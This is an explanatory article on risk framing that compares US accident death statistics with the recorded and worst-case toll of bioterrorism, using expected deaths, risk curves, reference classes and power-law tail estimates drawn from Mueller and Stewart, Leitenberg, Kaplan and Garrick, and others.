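# Comparing everyday accident deaths with worst-case bioterrorism: how risk framing affects policy priorities

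## What is being compared, and what does "risk" mean here?

Everyday accident deaths are deaths from frequent, mostly unrelated causes such as road crashes, falls and drownings. Their yearly total is large and changes slowly. Bioterrorism is the deliberate release of a disease agent or toxin by a non-state actor for a political, religious or similar end. It has killed very few people so far, but an epidemic started with an engineered pathogen could kill millions. Governments have limited money to protect people from either, so officials, economists and commentators often compare the two. They reach opposite conclusions, partly because they use "risk" for different quantities.

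### Two arguments that miss each other

One argument holds that the public should worry less about bioterrorism because accidents have killed far more people than terrorists have, and terrorists using diseases as weapons have killed fewer still. Popular versions compare deaths from terrorism with deaths from household objects. For example, *You're more likely to be fatally crushed by furniture*, published on the political science site Good Authority, compares the number of people terrorists have killed in the United States since September 11, 2001 with the number killed by falling televisions and furniture.

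John Mueller, a political scientist, and Mark Stewart, an engineer who studies infrastructure risk, make the case more carefully in *Responsible Counterterrorism Policy* (2014). They put an American's yearly chance of dying in a terrorist attack, by any weapon, at 1 in 4 million for 1970 to 2012. Their figures were 1 in 950,000 for drowning in a bathtub and 1 in 8,200 for dying in a traffic accident. They concluded that expensive efforts to reduce the terrorism risk further are scarcely justified.

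The opposite argument starts from what could happen. In September 2026, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates warned that artificial intelligence is powerful enough to drive events that "cause a billion deaths", but he did not say how likely this was. *Bill Gates warns AI is powerful enough to cause "a billion deaths"* (Scribner, 2026) reported the remark from a television interview, and *Bill Gates Issues a Chilling Warning* (IBTimes UK, 2026) linked it to biological weapons.

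Peter Bergen, a writer on terrorism, writes in *Terrorists and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2026) that terrorists since 2001 have only experimented with crude weapons of low lethality. He nonetheless expects AI and synthetic biology to let them create pathogens that earlier militants could not. He takes this fear seriously partly because AI industry leaders, not politicians, are raising it. That may be a reason to listen, but it does not show how likely an attack is.

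Both arguments can be true of the same danger, because one is based on an average over past years and the other on the largest toll its supporters think possible. People who cite the worst case will object that a comparison with bathtub deaths leaves out an attack that has not happened yet, while those who cite the record will answer a figure of a billion deaths by pointing out that many terrible things are possible. Neither side has given the likelihood of each toll between zero and the worst case.

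### Expected deaths and annual fatality risk

The consequence of an event is the damage it does if it occurs, counted here in deaths. Probability is harder to define. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, thought that much of the quarrel over the word came from using it for two ideas. They reserved "frequency" for the result of repeated trials, which can be counted, and used "probability" for a degree of belief. On their scale, giving a one-off event a probability of 0.632 means having the same confidence in it as in drawing, blindfolded, a coupon numbered 632 or lower from a basket of coupons numbered from 1 to 1,000.

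The yearly road toll is a frequency in this sense, while the chance of an engineered epidemic next year is a probability that nobody can look up. Kaplan and Garrick still thought such probabilities should be included. Where data are too thin, they wrote, "there is nothing else one can do but use probability."

Expected deaths combine the two ingredients. Multiply each possible death toll by its probability and add up the results, usually for one year:

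E = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + pₙxₙ

Here each x is a possible toll and each p is its probability. Annual fatality risk is a separate measure, the number of deaths per year from a cause divided by the population exposed to it.

In a hypothetical comparison of two causes of death, cause A kills exactly 100 people every year. Cause B has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing one million people and otherwise kills nobody.

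- Cause A: 1 × 100 = 100 expected deaths a year
- Cause B: 1/10,000 × 1,000,000 = 100 expected deaths a year

Suppose that, in a country of 300 million people, cause A kills 100 people every year, while cause B has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing a million people and otherwise kills no one. Both average 100 deaths a year, an annual fatality risk of 1 in 3 million per person, although B never kills 100 people in any single year. Over a century, A kills 10,000 people, while B has about a 99 percent chance of killing no one and about a 1 percent chance of killing a million or more.

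The two popular arguments lead to opposite conclusions about cause B. Someone who looks only at the past will most likely find no deaths and call B harmless, while someone who looks only at the worst case will call it 10,000 times as bad as A. But A and B have the same expected deaths.

### Risk as a curve

Many engineers define risk simply as expected value. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a chapter of an online engineering textbook, gives "probability times consequences" as an often-used definition and Kaplan and Garrick's as the more general one. Kaplan and Garrick thought "probability times consequences" was misleading because it assigns the same risk to a rare disaster and a frequent mishap whenever their products are equal.

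They defined risk as the full answer to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? Every scenario then yields a triplet, made up of a description s, a likelihood p and a consequence x. The risk is the complete set of them:

R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …, (sₙ, pₙ, xₙ)}

Kaplan and Garrick used "hazard" to mean a list of bad events and the damage they cause, without their likelihoods. A worst case is the most harmful outcome considered possible. If it is stated without its probability, it is a hazard in their sense but not yet a risk.

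Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 American estimate of the danger from nuclear plants, objected that no list of scenarios is ever complete. Kaplan and Garrick proposed adding an "other" category and giving it a probability, based partly on the fact that nothing in it has happened yet. They also pointed out that the objection applies equally to whatever a government might do instead. The "other" category matters more for bioterrorism than for road crashes because so few attacks have taken place.

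Kaplan and Garrick drew the whole set of scenarios as a risk curve. The horizontal axis shows the year's death toll, and the vertical axis shows the probability that the toll will be at least that large. To plot the curve, an analyst ranks the scenarios from mildest to worst and adds up their probabilities starting from the worst. The curve starts on the left at the probability of any deaths at all, never rises as it moves right, and ends at the largest possible toll. Engineers often call the version for deaths an FN curve and, according to TU Delft's *Risk Curve*, tend to plot it on logarithmic scales so that events of very different sizes fit on one chart.

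Causes A and B have very different curves on this chart. A's line stays at a probability of 1 up to 100 deaths, then drops to zero. B's line stays at 1 in 10,000 up to one million deaths. With linear scales on both axes, the area under a risk curve equals the expected deaths, which is 100 for both causes. Expected deaths alone therefore don't reflect the difference in shape.

The line for road deaths in a large country looks much like A's, staying high and then falling steeply near the usual yearly total. The line for bioterrorism is low but extends far to the right. People who cite bioterrorism's record are referring to the left end of its line, where the actual cases lie, while those who cite the worst case are referring to the point on the far right where it stops.

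Kaplan and Garrick added that when two risk curves cross, neither can be called the bigger risk. An analyst can force a ranking by scoring how bad each toll would be and averaging the scores, but in their view this loses a great deal of information. A person who cares only about the long-run number of deaths loses nothing by using expected deaths. But the Stanford risk analyst Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, calls the expected value a "simple but insufficient" definition because it fails decision makers who give extra weight to extreme outcomes. Paté-Cornell also wants the extremes included in the calculation, however improbable they look. A choice to ignore a rare but grave event should at least be explicit.

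Kaplan and Garrick argued that one curve is still not enough, because the analyst may be unsure where it lies. They therefore drew a family of curves, each with a stated level of confidence. These curves would lie close together for road deaths and far apart for bioterrorism. In the National Academies' *The Critical Contribution of Risk Analysis to Risk Management*, a committee that reviewed the US government's bioterrorism risk assessment judged such curves much easier to draw for natural disasters and chemical accidents than for bioterrorist attacks. The committee also heard officials use technical terms in ambiguous, conflicting and incorrect ways, and recommended that the Department of Homeland Security adopt a fixed vocabulary.

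### Which past cases count

Every probability drawn from experience depends on a reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate how likely a new case is. Mueller and Stewart put the risk from terrorism in the United States at 1 in 4 million for 1970 to 2012, but at 1 in 101,000 for 2001 alone, about 40 times as high. They defend the longer period by arguing that the September 11 attacks look like an aberration, since no other terrorist attack had done even a tenth as much damage. They say anyone who expects a sudden jump in violence needs to explain why it would happen.

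It is fair to ask which past events an estimate of bioterrorism risk is based on, but the answer differs from the one for terrorism in general. Most terrorist attacks have no effects that can spread from person to person, and there have been very few biological attacks. Natural epidemics do spread, but nobody chose to start them. Kaplan and Garrick met a milder form of this problem with power plants. They combined a plant's own history with that of plants "deemed to be 'similar'", which required judging which plants were similar. Paté-Cornell recalls that analysts of the first nuclear power plants drew on experience with the reactors in early US Navy submarines.

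The National Academies committee observed that terrorists can study a defence and shift to another target, whereas building stronger houses does not change the chance of an earthquake. Past attacks are therefore a weaker guide to future attacks than past earthquakes are to future earthquakes.

### Three questions in one comparison

Much of the confusion clears once three questions come apart.

Annual fatality risk is a person's chance of dying from something in a given year, and the comparison with bathtubs works reasonably well for this measure. Mueller and Stewart cite a review of 132 US federal decisions on cancer-causing substances in the environment, in which regulators never acted when a person's yearly risk was below 1 in 700,000. The yearly risk from terrorism, 1 in 4 million, is well below that. A traveller deciding whether to board a plane can sensibly rely on this measure alone.

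To estimate how much harm the country should expect in total, we need expected deaths and the risk curve used to calculate them. Mueller and Stewart count 119,000 accidental deaths in the United States in 2007. An attack that killed one million Americans would match that in expected deaths only if its yearly chance were about 12 percent. A large possible toll therefore does not by itself put bioterrorism ahead of accidents. Bioterrorism could still deserve attention at much lower odds, but the argument for that would have to rest on something other than the size of the toll.

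Where the next dollar does most good depends on how much risk a measure would remove and at what cost, not just on the size of the danger. To compare measures, governments use the value of a statistical life, which is the sum they will spend to prevent one expected death in cost-benefit analysis, not the value of any particular person's life. A rule that lowers the yearly risk of one million people by one in a million each prevents one expected death a year. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now comes with a figure of $14.2 million for 2025, so such a rule would be worth about $14.20 a year to each person it covers. Houser and Sunstein (2024), in *Best Practices for the Treatment of a Statistical Life*, told economists at the Department of Homeland Security to adopt the transport figure, then $13.2 million.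 On paper, a death on the road and a death in an attack therefore count equally.

Causes A and B each have 100 expected deaths a year. Suppose $100 million a year would prevent five of A's deaths, at $20 million each, while the same money would cut B's yearly chance from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 12,500, preventing 20 expected deaths at $5 million each. Only the spending on B passes the government's test, though different assumptions about what the money achieves could reverse that result. Kaplan and Garrick likewise argued that a buyer deciding whether to pay extra for a safer design has to ask what else the money could do, and automobile safety was one of their examples.

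Critics of the bathtub comparison object that it shifts from the personal question to the spending question. Anderson (2017), in *The Bathtub Fallacy and Risks of Terrorism*, discusses criticism by the columnist Justin Fox. Fox argued that household accidents are many small, unrelated events, so their average is steady, while terrorism includes rare and enormous ones. Bathtubs, unlike terrorists, are also useful. Anderson, a law professor, adds that comparing averages ends the analysis before anyone has weighed the costs and benefits of a particular security measure.

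The charge applies to the slogan more than to Mueller and Stewart, who treat acceptable risk, cost per life saved and cost-benefit analysis under separate headings. But it does apply to one step in their argument, where they conclude directly from a low average that further expensive efforts are scarcely justified. Their average describes terrorism "under current conditions of threat and security spending". If that spending is part of the reason the toll is low, we cannot tell from the toll what would happen without it. Mueller and Stewart think it is a considerable stretch to say that the spending explains most of the gap, and they may be right about the roughly $100 billion a year they were examining. Judging whether a particular biodefence programme is worth its cost still requires an estimate of how much that programme changes the odds or the toll.

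## How do the recorded death tolls compare?

Accidents have killed far more people than biological attacks, whichever source or year is used. Comparing death rates is harder because a rate depends on the place, population and definition of terrorism chosen, and each choice can greatly change the result.

### Accidents

*Mortality in the United States* (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, 2026), from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), gives the newest American total: 184,265 deaths in 2025 from unintentional injuries, the statistical name for accidents. Only heart disease and cancer killed more people. The count is provisional and will probably rise, because records of accidental deaths take longer than most to arrive. *Mortality in the United States, 2024* (Xu, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) gives final totals of 197,449 for 2024 and 222,698 for 2023. The toll fell by about 38,000,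 or 17 percent, from 2023 to 2025, although late records will probably reduce that drop somewhat.

Accident totals include deaths that few people picture when they hear the word "accident." Accidental poisonings, which include most drug overdoses, killed 75,761 people in 2024, according to CDC's *10 Leading Causes of Injury Deaths, United States, 2024*. They made up 38 percent of all accident deaths, and the total without them would be about 121,700. Falls killed another 43,020 people aged 65 or older.

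The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) estimates in *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* that about 36,640 people died on American roads in 2025, down from 39,254 in 2024. In a November press release, *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, the agency estimates 16,750 deaths for January to June 2026, 2.5 percent fewer than a year earlier, even though Americans drove slightly more miles.

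Drowning is much rarer. *Vital Signs* (Clemens, Moreland and colleagues, 2024) puts accidental drownings in the United States at about 4,000 a year but gives no separate figure for bathtubs. *Terrorism and Bathtubs* (Mueller and Stewart, 2018), the academic version of the argument, uses an older figure of 431 bathtub deaths in 2011, which would be roughly a tenth of drownings.

### Biological attacks

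Arms control researcher Milton Leitenberg calls the history of bioterrorism attempts by non-state actors "remarkably limited". His review essay *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of Bioterrorism* (2009) lists four significant episodes.

In 1984 the Rajneeshees, a religious cult, used salmonella, a bacterium that causes diarrhoea, in The Dalles, Oregon, in a failed attempt to influence a local election. People fell ill, but nobody died. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, tried between 1990 and 1993 to produce and release two biological agents. It never obtained a strain that could cause disease, and its attempts harmed no one. Aum did kill people in Tokyo in 1995, but with sarin, a chemical weapon, so those deaths are not counted here. Al-Qaeda began work on anthrax in Afghanistan in 1997 and had made almost no progress when allied soldiers raided its facilities in December 2001.

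The fourth episode is the only one that killed anyone. In September and October 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax to several American addresses. The letters infected 22 people, five of whom died. Some accounts report the same toll as 17 infected and five killed because they count the deaths separately.

Whether those five deaths count as bioterrorism depends on the definition. In August 2008 the FBI announced that Bruce Ivins, a scientist who had worked at the US Army's infectious disease institute for 27 years, was responsible. Nobody suggests that the army ordered the attack. The American toll is zero if bioterrorism means a release by a terrorist group, but five if it includes a lone insider with a political or similar aim, provided Ivins had one. Leitenberg treats the letters as an outlier in the record of terrorism because the sender was almost certainly a trained scientist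 with access to dangerous strains and good working conditions.

| Cause of death, United States | Period | Deaths | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accidents | 2025, provisional | 184,265 | Ahmad and colleagues |
| All accidents | 2024 | 197,449 | Xu and colleagues |
| Accidental poisoning | 2024 | 75,761 | CDC |
| Road crashes | 2025, estimate | 36,640 | NHTSA |
| Drowning | typical year | about 4,000 | Clemens and colleagues |
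| Bathtub drowning | 2011 | 431 | Mueller and Stewart |
| Biological attacks by non-state actors | 1901 to 2009 | 5 | Leitenberg |

At the 2025 rate, accidents kill five Americans about every 14 minutes. Leitenberg's count stops in 2009, but Bergen's 2026 account, which describes crude weapons with low lethality, covers the years since.

### Terrorism and bathtubs

Mueller and Stewart's table covers terrorism by any weapon, and nearly all of the deaths in it come from conventional attacks. These are some of its rows:

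| Hazard | Place and period | Deaths a year | Annual fatality risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accidents | US, 2014 | 136,000 | 1 in 2,350 |
| Traffic accidents | US, 2014 | 33,736 | 1 in 9,500 |
| Terrorism | Northern Ireland, 1970–2015 | 38 | 1 in 52,000 |
| Terrorism | US, 2001 | 2,982 | 1 in 101,000 |
| Drowning in bathtub | US, 2011 | 431 | 1 in 725,000 |
| Terrorism | UK, 1970–2016 | 47 | 1 in 1.3 million |
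| Terrorism | US, 1970–2016 | 74 | 1 in 4 million |
| Terrorism | Great Britain, 1970–2016 | 9 | 1 in 6.2 million |
| Lightning | US, 2006–2015 | 31 | 1 in 9.8 million |
| Terrorism | US, 2002–2016 | 8 | 1 in 39 million |

By these figures, an American was about five times as likely to drown in a bathtub as to die in a terrorist attack between 1970 and 2016, and more than 50 times as likely if the count begins in 2002. Estimates of the bathtub rate vary, however, and the same two researchers gave it as 1 in 950,000 in their 2014 paper.

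A similar calculation for bioterrorism spreads the five anthrax deaths over the nine years from 2001 to 2009 and a population of about 300 million, giving an annual risk of death of about 1 in 540 million. If the count starts in 2002, the rate is zero. Because the rate depends so heavily on one event and the choice of starting date, it is a weak guide to future risk.

Mueller and Stewart use the table to argue that terrorism falls below the level of risk that societies usually accept, which they put at roughly 1 in a million a year, or 300 to 400 annual deaths in a country of 330 million. Below that level, they say, people tend to do little about a hazard, though they add that there is no fixed pattern. Their evidence is mostly familiar cases. About 400 Americans a year drown in bathtubs, yet nobody routinely warns parents to take special care when bathing small children, and the law does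 not systematically require grab bars. Lightning deaths have fallen sharply since the 1940s, but Mueller and Stewart attribute most of the decline to changes unrelated to safety, such as fewer people working in the fields and the spread of cordless phones.

Mueller and Stewart had reached the same verdict in *Hardly Existential* (2010). They applied criteria that regulators in several countries use and judged the terrorism risk in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia low enough to be "acceptable".

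The rule describes what people and governments have tended to do, and showing that they were right requires a further argument. It also uses the average risk to one person in one year, so the hypothetical cause B, at 1 in 3 million, would easily pass. A government that applied only this rule would ignore some dangers that could kill a million of its citizens at once.

### How the choice of place, population and definition changes the figures

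Terrorists killed 2,198 people in the United Kingdom between 1970 and 2016. Of these, 1,759 died in Northern Ireland, which has only a small part of the country's population, so the risk there was about 120 times the risk in Great Britain. The average risk for the United Kingdom, 1 in 1.3 million, therefore describes neither place well. It is below the one-in-a-million threshold for acceptable risk, while Northern Ireland's risk, 1 in 52,000, is far above it. Even so, the risk to a resident of Northern Ireland was less than a fifth of an American's risk of dying on the roads.

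Mueller and Stewart's claim excludes war zones, where they say the vast majority of what people call terrorism takes place. Their comparison therefore has little bearing on countries in civil war, and a worldwide average would mix two very different situations.

Accident risks also depend on the population in the denominator. Mueller and Stewart say that about half of the Americans who drown in bathtubs are babies and infants. If that half were all under five, an age group of about 20 million in 2011, the annual risk would be about 1 in 90,000 for that group and 1 in 1.4 million for everyone else. The figure of 1 in 725,000 would then be about twice the risk for people five and older, and about an eighth of the risk for younger children.

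The death toll from terrorism depends on which attacks are counted. Mueller and Stewart took their death counts from the Global Terrorism Database, which covers more than 150,000 incidents worldwide, and kept only incidents that met four conditions. The attackers had to be pursuing a political, economic, religious or social goal. They had to intend to coerce, intimidate or send a message to people beyond the immediate victims. The act had to fall outside legitimate warfare, and there had to be essentially no doubt that it was terrorism. This gives eight American deaths a year for 2002 to 2016. Counting only Islamist attacks gives about six, an annual risk of 1 in 50 million.

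The classification of a single attack can matter even more. In 2016 a gunman killed 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando, Florida, more than 40 percent of the 117 terrorism deaths in the United States from 2002 to 2016. The table has a separate row for mass public shootings unrelated to terrorism, which killed 29 people a year, so where such deaths appear depends on an investigator's view of the gunman's motive.

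None of these choices brings the American death toll from terrorism close to the toll from road accidents, but they can push it above the toll from bathtub accidents, and 2001 alone is enough to do so. The safest version of the slogan therefore compares terrorism with traffic, falls or poisoning, where the gap is wide enough to hold under any reasonable definition.

### The biological version

In the book chapter *Assessing the Threat of Bioterrorism*, Leitenberg makes the same kind of comparison using illness instead of household accidents. The chapter compares five deaths from biological attack with annual US deaths from cancer (about 565,000), tobacco (440,000), obesity (perhaps 400,000 or more) and infections caught in hospital (99,000). These four figures add up to roughly 1.5 million.

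That total is too high because it counts some deaths twice. Many of the people tobacco kills die of cancer, and obesity deaths also overlap with cancer deaths. Without tobacco and obesity, the total is still about 664,000 deaths a year, so the double counting has little effect on the argument.

Leitenberg lists 6 million deaths a year worldwide from HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, 5 million from smoking, 3.5 million from diarrhoeal disease and none from bioterrorism. Poverty, measles and war bring the total to about 24 million, although "poverty" surely overlaps with several of the other causes. Leitenberg was objecting to American efforts to persuade African health officials to treat bioterrorism as a primary concern when their countries had too few trained staff to deal with the diseases already killing people.

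Leitenberg then compared the death tolls with US spending. According to the 2009 review, the US government had authorised $57 billion for biological weapons prevention and defence since the anthrax letters. The later chapter gives $64 billion appropriated. An authorisation sets a spending limit, while an appropriation supplies the money, so the two figures do not measure quite the same thing. The proposed yearly rate also differs, at $10 billion in the review and $7 billion in the chapter. All of these figures are more than fifteen years old.

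The $64 billion was meant to prevent future deaths, and the five deaths in 2001 don't show how many it prevented, so a figure of $12.8 billion per death is meaningless. Leitenberg's stronger point is about what the money displaced. Between 2000 and 2008, the CDC's funding for chronic disease stayed almost flat while its funding for bioterrorism rose sharply. The National Institutes of Health, the main federal funder of medical research, was spending only about $220 million a year on antibiotic resistance, and a substantial part of that went to microbes of interest to biodefence. Leitenberg accepts that the spending improved the country's readiness for an attack but says that much of it brought no wider benefit to public health.

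Leitenberg writes that if causes of death were prioritized by how many people they kill, the money would go overwhelmingly to smoking, obesity and resistant infections. As with accidents, that holds only if extra money would save lives there at a reasonable cost. Leitenberg also does not conclude from the five deaths that a mass-casualty attack will never happen. The 2009 review warns that one may well come "sooner rather than later", because years of public alarm have advertised biological weapons to terrorists.

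### Is the toll low because protection works?

Former vice president Dick Cheney claimed in 2009 that security measures after September 11 had saved "perhaps hundreds of thousands of lives". If he was right, comparing deaths from terrorism with deaths in bathtubs understates how dangerous terrorism would be without those measures.

Mueller and Stewart reviewed 124 plots by Islamist extremists to attack targets in the United States between September 11, 2001 and the end of 2017. The plotters carried out 27 of them in some form and killed people in ten, an average of six deaths a year. The authorities broke up the other 97. Mueller and Stewart judged most of those plotters to be naive, gullible amateurs whose schemes were especially inept when no FBI infiltrator was helping them. They estimate that the yearly toll might have risen to 12, or perhaps 18, if the authorities had left all 97 plots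 alone.

Officials often reply that they have stopped other plots they cannot disclose. *Washington Post* reporter Dana Priest asked for examples, even in general terms, and received none. Marc Sageman, a terrorism specialist who had access to classified reports, told Mueller that he had seen no significant plot that the government had stopped and kept secret. Security may also have deterred some terrorists before they began, and Mueller and Stewart grant that airports and military bases have become harder to attack. But shopping malls, trains and crowds remain open, and a determined attacker could have gone there instead.

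This is good evidence that security did not prevent deaths in the hundreds of thousands. The figure of 18 is less certain, since it rests on a judgement of how competent the arrested men were, and a review of discovered plots cannot count people who never began a plot. One comparison weakens the paper's case. The paper notes that the United Kingdom spends about half as much as the United States on counterterrorism, relative to its size, yet also lost about six people a year to terrorists after 2001. But Britain has about a fifth of America's population, and the paper's own table puts its risk for 2002 to 2016 at 1 in 11.8 million, more than three times the American figure. This gap does not prove that the extra American spending works, because Western Europe is easier for attackers to enter, as the paper points out, but it certainly does not suggest that the spending is useless.

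Leitenberg counts no American deaths from bioterrorism in the twentieth century, and Aum Shinrikyo had failed by 1993. The large increase in biodefence spending cannot explain either fact because it came later. It might explain some of the lack of attacks after 2001, although Leitenberg found no public sign that any international terrorist group had started a biological weapons programme in those years. Intervention did play a part in al-Qaeda's case, because soldiers ended its project, but by Leitenberg's account the group was extremely incompetent and had barely begun.

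Biodefence programmes can also add to the danger. Leitenberg estimates that before 2001, several hundred American scientists worked with the microbes that most concern biodefence officials. By August 2008 the government had authorised 14,797 people at 399 institutions to do so. In June 2009 the army institute that had employed Ivins reported finding 9,202 vials that were not listed in its records. According to the FBI, the only fatal biological attack on the list came from inside the defence programme, so expanding that programme could raise the risk it was meant to lower. A count of past deaths cannot show whether the vaccines, detectors and drugs that came with the expansion outweigh the extra risk.

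### Do benefits spoil the comparison?

Fox quoted the risk analyst Baruch Fischhoff, who said "people tolerate risks where they see benefit", to support the objection that bathtubs, unlike terrorists, are useful. Accepting the risk of driving to work does not mean accepting an equal risk of murder.

Mueller and Stewart agree that people accept the risk of cars because of their benefits. Americans tolerate some 40,000 deaths and two million disabling injuries a year in return for mobility, and they would reject a speed limit of 13 miles an hour, which would prevent most of those deaths. But when the risk of death is below about 1 in a million, they think benefits stop making much difference. People do little about the risk from either bathtubs, which are useful, or lightning, which isn't. Research proposals on a disease that kills six people a year also tend to go unfunded, even though the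 disease has no benefits.

Their examples show that a hazard with no benefits can escape attention when it is rare enough. They are weaker evidence that the public would treat deliberate killings the way it treats lightning deaths, since spending on counterterrorism suggests the opposite. Critics add that an attack spreads fear and economic damage well beyond its victims, which a death count doesn't include.

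The benefit of a hazard matters most when the proposal is to get rid of it. Banning cars would take away people's mobility, while ending terrorism would take away nothing they value. But most safety measures preserve the benefit. A grab bar prevents falls without stopping anyone from bathing, and better roads and cars have cut deaths per mile driven by more than 90% over the past century, even as Americans drove far more. The usefulness of bathtubs is therefore irrelevant when a government chooses between grab bars and detectors for airborne anthrax.

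## Why can a long quiet record mislead?

### Where the count begins

In *Terrorists vs. Chairs*, a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied to the article on terrorism and falling furniture, which covered deaths since the attacks of September 11, 2001. He pointed out that counting from September 12 gives 5 to 10 terrorism deaths a year, while counting from September 10 gives about 200.

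He then did the same with Haiti, where an earthquake killed about 100,000 people on January 12, 2010. If he counted from January 13, he could truthfully write that furniture killed more Haitians than earthquakes did, but if he started two days earlier, earthquakes killed 20,000 Haitians a year. Neither figure is much help in deciding how strongly to build a house in Port-au-Prince.

Alexander did not think any starting date was obviously fair. A fixed period, such as the last fifty years, stops an author from picking a convenient date, but the average still falls suddenly when a disaster drops out of the period. Alexander used flu as an example, putting ordinary deaths at 20,000 a year worldwide and deaths in the 1918 pandemic at 100 million. When he wrote, this made the average for the past century about one million a year, but three years later it would fall to 20,000, although flu would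 be no less dangerous. His 20,000 looks more like an American toll than a worldwide one, and 100 million is at the top of the usual range for 1918, but the average would also fall suddenly with better figures.

A count that begins just after a record disaster will nearly always show an improvement, even if the danger hasn't changed. *Additional comments on Cirillo and Taleb(2014)*, by Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former trader who writes about extreme events, tests this on war deaths. The paper describes the psychologist Steven Pinker as having argued that violence fell after 1945. Taleb simulated 100,000 histories that began with a war as deadly as the Second World War, kept the danger of war constant afterwards, and fitted a trend line to each. The real trend was a fall of about 156,000 deaths per conflict. The simulated trends averaged a fall of 28,000, with a standard deviation of 404,000,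 so chance alone could easily have produced the real one. War may still have become less dangerous since 1945, but Taleb argues that these data are too erratic to show it.

### What quiet years can rule out

If an event has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, the chance that it doesn't happen in 25 years is 0.99^25, or 78 percent. Even over 75 years, the chance that it doesn't happen is 47 percent.

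Statisticians also work in the other direction, from the quiet years to the rate. They look for the yearly chance p at which n quiet years would be a 5 percent fluke:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, if an event has not happened in n years, we can be about 95 percent confident that its yearly chance is below 3/n, provided that chance has stayed the same. No non-state group has killed a million people with a disease in the past 75 years, so the upper limit on the yearly chance is about 4 percent. At one million deaths per event, that limit means 40,000 expected deaths a year, more than the 36,640 people who died on American roads in 2025.

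The 40,000 figure is only an upper limit, and a yearly chance of zero fits the record at least as well. The record does rule out higher rates. To match the 184,265 American accident deaths of 2025, an attack that killed a million Americans would need a yearly chance of about 18 percent, and at that rate the chance of 75 years without an attack would be less than 1 in a million. But lowering the upper limit on the yearly chance to 1 in 10,000, the chance assigned to the hypothetical cause B, would take 30,000 years without an attack.

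Mueller and Stewart use quiet years as evidence against two well-known forecasts of nuclear terrorism. In 2004 the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison judged that a nuclear terrorist attack on America within a decade was more likely than not. In 2007 the physicist Richard Garwin put the chance of a nuclear explosion in an American or European city, by terrorists or by other means, at 20 percent a year. At that rate, the chance of no such explosion in the following eleven years would have been only about 9 percent, so his figure was probably too high.

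Alexander describes a friend who worries about a much lower rate, one nuclear attack a century that kills three million people. That would still be 30,000 expected deaths a year. At 1 percent a year, the chance of eleven years without an attack is 90 percent, so the evidence that counts against Garwin barely weakens the friend's estimate, though it doesn't support it either.

### An average that depends on the cap

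Attacks vary in size, so an analyst also needs to estimate how likely each size is. Many researchers think terrorism follows a heavy-tailed distribution, in which rare, very large events cause much or most of the total harm. The risk from those events is called tail risk.

A power law is a simple distribution of this kind. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, used one to estimate the danger from biological attacks. They took its exponent from Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007), in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, who had fitted it to past chemical and biological attacks. On this curve, the chance that an attack kills more than x people is

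P(more than x deaths) = x^(−0.5) = 1/√x

One attack in 10 kills more than 100 people, one in 100 kills more than 10,000, and one in 1,000 kills more than a million. A death toll a hundred times higher is only ten times less likely. Because the tolls grow faster than the probabilities shrink, the average death toll has no limit unless the analyst sets a maximum toll.

Suppose no attack can kill more than M people, so that any attack that would have passed M kills exactly M. As with any risk curve, the average toll is the area underneath. Between 0 and 1 the curve has a height of 1, because every attack on it kills at least one person, and that part of the area is 1. Between 1 and M the area is the integral of 1/√x, which is 2√M − 2. Together:

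Average deaths per attack = 1 + (2√M − 2) = 2√M − 1

| Largest possible toll (M) | Average deaths per attack | Share of expected deaths from attacks killing more than a million |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 199 | none |
| 1 million | 1,999 | none |
| 100 million | 19,999 | 95% |
| 5 billion | 141,420 | 99.3% |

Raising the assumed cap on deaths from one million to five billion raises the average per attack about seventyfold. With the higher cap, half of all expected deaths come from the one attack in 71,000 that reaches five billion. Researchers cannot determine the right cap from past attacks, because none has come near it.

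On the same curve, half of all attacks kill four people or fewer. Someone who watched 75 attacks would have a 93 percent chance of seeing none that killed more than a million people. We should therefore expect a long run of small attacks whether the cap is one million or five billion deaths.

### How far to trust that curve

The exponent of 0.5 comes from only 19 attacks. Clauset and colleagues grouped chemical and biological weapons together and counted the injured along with the dead. The 19 attacks caused about 5,200 casualties, including 5,012 from Aum Shinrikyo's sarin attack in Tokyo, a count that Clauset and colleagues note is erroneously high. The other 18 attacks averaged about 11 casualties each.

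With so few cases, the exponent has a standard error of 0.2. If the true value is 0.7, the average toll with a cap of five billion drops from 141,420 to about 2,700. If it is 0.3, the average rises to about 8.8 million. The average therefore varies more than three-thousandfold within one standard error of the estimated exponent.

The curve also fits the record of deaths badly. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume one attack a year, based on a list of 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014. Many incidents in such lists are hoaxes, threats or attacks that hurt nobody, and only one of the 42, the anthrax letters, killed anyone. If all 42 had followed the curve, about 19 would have killed more than five people. Applying the curve only to deadly attacks, at a rate of one in 42 years, makes more sense. Expected deaths then fall from about 141,000 a year to about 3,400 with a cap of five billion,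 and to about 48 with a cap of one million.

The estimate also requires a very long extrapolation, because five billion deaths is a billion times the toll of the anthrax letters. Under a power law, the step from 10 deaths to 10,000 is exactly as hard as the step from 10,000 to 10 million, and there are physical reasons to doubt this. A chemical, or a microbe that does not spread between people, can harm only those exposed to its release. A contagious disease can spread further, but to kill most of humanity it would have to reach remote populations, overcome rare genetic resistance, and get past detection and treatment. Millett and Snyder-Beattie list these obstacles, call their method a "naive power law extrapolation", and warn that their estimates could be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

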